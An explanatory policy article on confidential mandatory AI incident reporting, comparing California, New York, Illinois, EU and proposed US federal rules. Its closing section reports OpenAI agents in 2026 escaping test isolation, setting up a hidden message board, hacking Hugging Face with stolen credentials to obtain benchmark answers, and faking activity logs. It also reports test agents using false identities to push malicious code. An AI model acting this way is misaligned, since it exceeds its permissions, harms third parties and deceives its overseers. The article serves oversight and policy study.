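# Confidential mandatory incident reporting among frontier AI developers

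## What is confidential mandatory incident reporting, and why is it proposed for frontier AI?

Under confidential mandatory incident reporting, companies must by law tell a public authority when something goes wrong with their products, and the authority keeps some of the reported information from the public. Aviation regulators in Europe and car safety regulators in the United States have used such systems for years. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, some of them not yet in force, extend compulsory reporting to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

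Members of the US Congress have proposed national incident reporting systems. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would open a confidential channel to both developers and the public, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

### Frontier developers, incidents and near misses

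A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. Most laws identify these companies by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some add a test of revenue. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute is an appealing measure because a company can estimate it before training starts and whoever runs the data centre can check the figure. They also warn that compute predicts risk poorly, and would use it at most as a first filter.

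An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or a safeguard against harm fails. Both happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran evaluations in which it gave agents internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that agents invented false identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The episode ended harmlessly only because the maintainer refused.

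There is disagreement over whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts them, while the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy body, and the EU's AI Act rest mainly on harm that has already happened (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). In a statute, the definition also serves as the *trigger*, the legal test for whether a company must report an event. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument that imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. Excluding near misses leaves out many events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a healthcare estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, though they have no comparable figure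 for AI.

### Compulsory or voluntary, public or confidential

Incident reporting systems differ in whether a law requires reports or an organisation invites them, and in whether the recipient publishes the reports or keeps them confidential. All four combinations have working examples.

| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Nuclear plant operators must notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of safety events, and the commission publishes the notices. | Car and tyre makers must send the US road safety agency quarterly data on claims and complaints, and the agency withholds part of it. |
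| Voluntary | Anyone may submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which posts accepted cases online. | Pilots may report errors and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whose staff remove the names. |

Few reporting schemes are entirely public or entirely confidential. The carmakers' scheme is partly confidential, in that the authority sees the whole report and the public sees some of it, or only totals. Bommasani and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, in which reports to government would be confidential but agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies.

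Reporting also differs from information sharing, some of which the AI industry already does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, describes reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, whereas sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the forum has piloted sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and confidential, and the companies do not have to tell any government what they share.

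A reporting law has to specify more than that reporting is confidential and mandatory. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven dimensions on which these systems vary. The right-hand column below applies those dimensions to a confidential mandatory regime for frontier developers.

| Dimension | Options | What "confidential and mandatory" settles |
|---|---|---|
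| Policy goal | Learning from incidents; accountability for harm | Nothing |
| Who files and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Developers file; the recipient is open |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Nothing |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | The authority knows the company; others may not |
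| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public, audit, regulatory action | Disclosure to the public has limits |

The four levels of risk form a sequence. A model's ability to write working malware is a *hazard*. Releasing that model to the public creates a *situation*, which Wei and Heim liken to an incident waiting to happen. If the model then fakes a video of a politician and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, that is a *near miss*. If criminals use a cyberweapon that the model wrote, that is a *harm event*. Outsiders can often notice harm events, but testing is usually the only way to find hazards, and the developer is best placed to do it.

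The policy goal is the hardest part of designing a reporting system. Wei and Heim found that systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals conflict. People describe their mistakes freely when they face no consequences, but accountability requires that consequences be possible. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. A single mandatory system for AI developers would have to manage this conflict, and confidentiality is one of the few ways to do so.

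### What confidentiality can hide

That framework has no separate row for keeping a report's contents secret. The last row covers this as part of what the recipient may do with a report, while the anonymity row concerns only who sent it. A law can grant either protection without the other.

Hiding the reporter's identity works well for pilots but does much less for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, concede that readers may infer the developer from the evaluations a report describes, and they would name the developer to trusted government bodies anyway. An authority also cannot question the company that filed a report if it does not know which company that was.

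A report can name the company but leave out sensitive content. Kolt and colleagues propose incident reports that describe the hazardous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods and data. Reports can also use categories instead of narrative. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends categories broad enough that several reports fall into each, and acknowledges that this loses detail.

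A law can also bar particular readers, and each bar answers a different fear:

- Keeping reports from the public protects a company's reputation.
- Keeping them from competitors protects its trade secrets.
- Keeping them from people suing the company stops a safety report from becoming evidence against its author. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from use in court.
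- Keeping them from other agencies limits punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US pilots, may not use ASRS reports against them, with certain exceptions.

A legislature can adopt any of these protections without the others. For example, it could let the public read a report but bar plaintiffs from relying on it.

### The case for compulsion

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, base the case for mandatory reporting on this gap and on companies' reluctance to reveal serious events. Published information does little to close the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use.

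Kolt and colleagues list four reasons companies are reluctant to report: loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear of going first, since a company that reports alone exposes itself while its rivals stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that scrutiny falls hardest on companies that volunteer information. A duty that binds every frontier developer removes the fear of going first but leaves the other three concerns in place.

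Voluntary systems can overcome such fears, and the standard example is aviation's ASRS. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it, and it has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the Federal Railroad Administration copied the design, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation, because AI developers compete intensely and their industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. The early record supports their doubt. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that databases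 without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect events that have already drawn media attention.

Some evidence also supports making reporting mandatory. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average. But a requirement does not guarantee reports, and Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

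The industry's main worry is that reporting requirements will be too broad. The Frontier Model Forum argues that wide triggers would make serious events harder to spot among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings informally, so it would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Others would run mandatory and voluntary reporting side by side. Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds reports from citizens.

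### The case for some secrecy

Confidentiality can be useful even when reporting is mandatory, because a law can compel a company to file a report more easily than it can compel candour. The company usually learns of the event first, judges whether it meets the reporting trigger and writes the description. Wei and Heim recount how carmakers, facing vague duties to hand over documents about defects, gave the regulator misleading answers and denied that problems concerned safety; one later recalled vehicles for a fault it had denied. Wei and Heim also note that firms fearing lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. Unlike a fine for late filing, protection from litigation addresses that motive.

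Protecting trade secrets is a valid reason to keep some information from the public, but it covers less than companies tend to suggest. Bommasani and colleagues observe that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that developers can give more sensitive facts to the government alone, if it stores them securely.

Details that would help an attacker are harder to handle. A software company can usually patch a flaw before disclosing it, but a language model's failures are probabilistic and harder to remove, so a published attack method may keep working. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, also often works on other models. This is a reason to keep the method from the public and, equally, to tell other developers, who may have the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues therefore prefer to warn those who can fix a flaw before describing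 it publicly, and they reject permanent secrecy as a defence.

### The objection to secrecy

Critics answer that secrecy shields companies and deprives the public of warnings. For example, Wei and Heim report that manufacturers in product liability cases have used broad court orders and confidential settlements to hide defects while customers kept using the products. A confidential reporting law could also keep defects hidden, at lower cost to companies, if they could cite their filings as proof of good conduct and no outsider could read them.

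Confidentiality also keeps reports from the people most likely to use them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify technological harms, partly because governments have few people to do it. Arnold and Llerena found that much of the useful analysis after the Hugging Face breach came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI and its competitors who posed questions in public. An agency reading reports alone may lack the skill to ask such questions. It may also be unwilling to, since regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that reflect badly on their own supervision.

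These objections are strong against hiding that an incident occurred, when and at which company it happened, and what kind of harm it did or threatened, because people need those facts to protect themselves and to judge the regulator. They are weak against hiding a working attack or a training method. The main dispute is over accounts of causes and failed safeguards, the information that both outside experts and plaintiffs' lawyers would most like to have.

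### Why the car industry

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency may refuse only if an exemption applies. One exemption covers *confidential business information*, which is commercial information that a government receives and may legally withhold.

The car industry shows how that statute affects compulsory safety reports. Under the TREAD Act of 2000, vehicle and equipment makers must send *early warning reports* to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that oversees recalls. Companies and consumer advocates fought in court over which of the data the public could see. Researchers can now use more than twenty years of reports and recalls to study whether the scheme found defects sooner. Wei and Heim did not include the car industry among their nine, but in one respect it resembles AI more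 closely than aviation does. Early warning reports come from large rival manufacturers with trade secrets to guard and customers who may sue, whereas reports to aviation's ASRS come from individuals worried about their licences.

The comparison with carmakers has limits. A carmaker sells many thousands of near-identical vehicles, so a defect can show up as a rising number of complaints. A frontier developer's most serious incident may happen only once, inside its own laboratory, with a model no customer has used.

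## What must frontier developers report today, and who may read the reports?

Frontier developers currently have two reporting duties, one in the European Union and one in California. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, and their versions take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before and convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The changes in that version brought several definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier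 AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

All three states define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes computing used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

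### The four categories of critical safety incident

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, almost word for word. It has four categories:

- Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The laws cover "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".
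- Catastrophe, or "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control, or "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception, in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The behaviour must arise outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

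The catastrophe category depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and harm from information that was already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form does not count either.

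If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the state laws would not require the developer to report the theft, even though whoever held the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. An injury months later might make the theft reportable, but by then the report would be much less useful as a warning.

California's legislators narrowed this wording to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists the changes they made. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement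 for independent audits.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower provisions than in its reporting rules. The broader definition counts theft of model weights that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property" of any amount, and it applies to foundation models generally, including those below the frontier threshold. It determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but does not expand what companies must report.

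Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage. But reporting it depends on the developer's own judgement that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws contain no method for measuring that risk and no definition of "loss of control". Under this wording, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in July 2026 without creating a duty to report.

### The European duty

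The EU requires reports on a wider range of incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The provider must also inform national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

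The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, as can property damage well below a billion dollars.

A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code sets a different deadline for each kind of event, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

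- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that had signed the Code would report the intelligence-service theft, which goes unreported in California, to the AI Office within five days.

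*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a 2026 comparison of the two systems by Gomez and colleagues, which found that the central terms of SB 53 have no direct counterpart in EU law and that neither system has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. A model that caused fifty separate thefts of $30 million each would do $1.5 billion in damage without meeting California's single-incident test.

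### The enacted laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
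| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
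| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same as California | Date, why the event qualifies, short description | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds the chain of events and the root cause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
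| Public access | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information |
| Totals | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 | No duty |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the office that normally receives reports.

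The difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline matters less than when each period begins. California's begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that spends three weeks working out whether a strange event met the definition could argue that it had not discovered an incident until the end. New York's begins when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did, so the same investigation would probably make the report late.

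The states require so little information that a developer could comply with a few sentences giving the date, the category and a plain description of the incident. No state requires it to name the model, explain the cause, say which safeguard failed or describe any remedy. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to. California and Illinois direct their agencies to review developers' reports, but neither reporting law gives the agency its own power to demand documents or question staff. In all three states, members of the public may also report incidents, but officials need not review those reports.

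Illinois went further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The audits cover the section of the law on published safety frameworks, risk disclosures and related duties, but not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor will therefore check how a developer says it identifies and responds to incidents, and whether it follows those procedures. The auditor does not have to establish whether the developer reported every incident to the state.

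The European penalty is much larger. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the AI Act, but up to $1 million per violation in California. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

How well SB 53 works will also depend on decisions that the statute leaves to officials. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, lists how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It adds that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

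### Who may read a state report

Each state exempts incident reports from its public records law. The exemption covers the entire report, including the date of the incident and the company's name, for which the argument for secrecy is weakest. The California constitution required the Legislature to justify this limit on public access. The Legislature found that publishing the reports could endanger people or hamper officials still dealing with an incident.

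The exemption covers little beyond requests for government records. A developer may still publish its own account. None of the three states bars the use of a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prevents an Attorney General from relying on it. The RAISE Act and SB 315 state that they create no private right to sue for violations, but all three laws preserve existing rights and remedies. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary law and ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report. The laws therefore keep reports from the public and competitors but leave them open to Attorneys General and plaintiffs, who are among the readers companies fear most.

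Officials may share reports, within limits that differ by state. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office has more discretion. It may share reports with other governmental entities and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. It may also weigh trade secrets and security, but need not. Reports it shares remain exempt from New York's public records law.

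California and Illinois do not list other states or foreign governments among the recipients of reports, but New York's broader phrase could cover both. No state sets up a way to warn other developers, so most of what those developers learn from the official system will come from the yearly totals.

California's Office of Emergency Services must send the first of these reports to the Legislature and the Governor by 1 January 2027, a date also listed in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The New York and Illinois reports also include recommended changes to the law. Because there are so few frontier developers and the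 definition of an incident is so narrow, the early totals may well be zero or close to it. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report, and the total alone will not show which.

Officials in each state can also designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply with the state's rule by meeting the federal one. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so its office could stop learning of incidents once developers switch to federal reporting. Illinois will accept only a federal system that also includes independent audits.

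### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use their newest models inside the company before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. The public cannot observe a model that is used only internally. To address this, all three states separately require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

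The default interval for these summaries is three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the office must agree to the change. The summaries are also exempt from the public records laws. In California and Illinois, only government personnel with a "specific need to know" may see them, while New York limits access to authorised personnel.

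Governments may learn more from this duty than from incident reporting, because a developer owes the summaries on a regular schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made, so the state learns only about the risks that the company chose to assess. SB 53 gives some protection against a company that stops assessing risks, because it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses risk from internal use.

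In another late change, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed internal risk assessments from the material developers would have had to publish and instead required these confidential summaries to be sent to the Office of Emergency Services. California's rules on passing incident reports to other parts of government do not mention the summaries, but New York's office may share both the reports and the summaries.

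### Other countries

China, the other country where companies build frontier models, relies on rules for online content and network security. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a larger incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than any American state sets, but the Chinese rules cover only illegal content and network failures, so they would not apply to a model that deceived its developer without causing either.

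The countries that host no frontier developer have mostly extended older reporting systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, whose sample includes the EU, found that reporting duties run through channels borrowed from other fields. These duties fall on companies that deploy AI or already answer to a regulator, and seldom on the company that built the model. Only 22 percent of the provisions it catalogued, on reporting and other subjects, are in binding law. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

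### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The bills in Congress have broader reporting triggers than the state laws. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable event has occurred. The Secretary would set a shorter deadline for events that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill contains no compute threshold. Instead, the Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, giving particular weight to what a model can do.

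Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access, even if nobody was harmed. They would also have to report thefts of weights and attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. Several categories cover abilities, such as speeding up cyberattacks, weapons development or AI research. In Wei and Heim's terms these abilities are hazards, and no state law requires developers to report hazards as incidents.

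The bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report a serious event that was reasonably likely and failed to occur only because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's conduct "or other fortuity". The software maintainer who refused malicious code from the UK AI Security Institute's agents was that kind of third party. Developers would not have to report every attempt that their safeguards blocked, but as a result the reports would not show how often those safeguards were needed.

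The duty would exclude behaviour during testing only if the test was designed to elicit the behaviour and was its only cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. The state laws exclude behaviour in such tests without requiring the last two conditions.

Moran's bill would require a report to contain more than a state report does. The developer would have to give the attack method, the vulnerability, any safeguard failure and other information about causes, as far as it knows them, and supplement the report as it learns more. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect records and impose penalties of up to $2 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence, so a report thirty days late could cost the developer up to $60 million.

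In exchange the bill offers developers much stronger protection than any state does:

- FOIA and state disclosure laws would not reach the reports.
- Nobody could obtain a report through discovery or use it as evidence against the developer, in civil or criminal proceedings.
- No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it.

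The bill's exceptions would let agencies use a report to respond to a danger, and let the Secretary use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. A plaintiff could still prove the same facts from independent evidence. But a regulator that learned from a report that a company's safeguards were inadequate could not use the report to justify new rules for the company, unless it was acting to prevent a risk to public safety or national security. Much of the bill's practical effect would depend on the scope of that last exception, which the text does not settle.

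The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill does not require anything to be published, including totals, so the public would learn less than under the state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced *The FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach of Hugging Face. The bill uses the same four categories as the states but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or "loss of control of such model", even if no one was killed or injured. They would have 72 hours to file a federal report of a weight theft that California does not require them to report.

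Developers would report confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Like the states, the bill would require little in each report. Developers would have to give the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and regulations would determine anything further. Unlike Moran's bill, this one would not give the government subpoena power to follow up a report. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the bill, points out that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, those models could escape the reporting duty.

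The most disputed part of the July text concerned state law. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as overriding new state laws on incident reporting, third-party audits and risk disclosure. The sponsors' list of affected statutes also included SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which states had already enacted. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters defended uniform standards as better than a patchwork of fifty state laws. A developer would file one report instead of several, and the federal trigger would be broader than the state triggers it replaced. But states would lose their own reports, and they could not tighten the rules if the federal office proved weak.

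The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Trahan has since revised it, and that the new text would not override stronger state laws. The same article describes two rival proposals that rely less on what companies choose to report. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see some incidents without waiting for a filing. Neither would override stronger state laws.

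### California's proposed changes

California may rewrite its law before Congress acts. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations include expanded incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and independent testing of models during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

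The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms as the reason for the changes. SB 53 currently requires a developer to report such an escape only if it injures someone, amounts to a catastrophe or involves the kind of deception the law describes.

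## Why was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face not reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers for about two and a half days, and state officials concluded that California law did not require OpenAI to report it. California had the only state incident reporting law for frontier AI in force at the time. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth, deception, requires no harm but sets three conditions, and it is doubtful that the breach met all three.

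### From the first messages to the breach

The events that led to the breach began two months earlier, during training. In May and June OpenAI was developing several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In many of these tasks, the agents were supposed to work offline and separately from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service on 12 May. Others replied, and the service became an unofficial message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet.

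An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know the message board existed. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked the internal service offline. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

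One of these tests was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that stop its public products from carrying out attacks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere.

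By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the message board. Between 10 and 12 July they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might store the answers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some agents described the attack as arguably unauthorised in their written reasoning, but it continued. Many already had the correct answer and carried on only because they believed that the grading software also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

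Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Meanwhile, agents had attacked OpenAI's own network, gaining administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company then notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, instead attributes to OpenAI the claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The difference would matter under a reporting law like California's, where the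 deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident.

### Three categories that require harm

The first category, theft of or tampering with model weights, applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody did, so the breach does not fall under it, whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI's network.

The breach comes closer to the catastrophe category. A catastrophic risk must involve one of several kinds of conduct, and the breach involved two. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the scale the category requires. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm at Hugging Face as limited.

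OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and the Attorney General's complaint calls such events "loss-of-control incidents". Under the reporting law, however, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the incident to the state, even though California is suing the company over it.

### The deception category

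The deception category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. Public information at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

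Later evidence makes the innocent reading less plausible. Mission Local, drawing on the independent investigation that followed, reports that agents faked parts of their activity logs. A false log deceives anyone who relies on it to monitor the system. But the law does not define "deceptive", so a developer could still argue that the word implies intention, which is hard to establish in an AI system.

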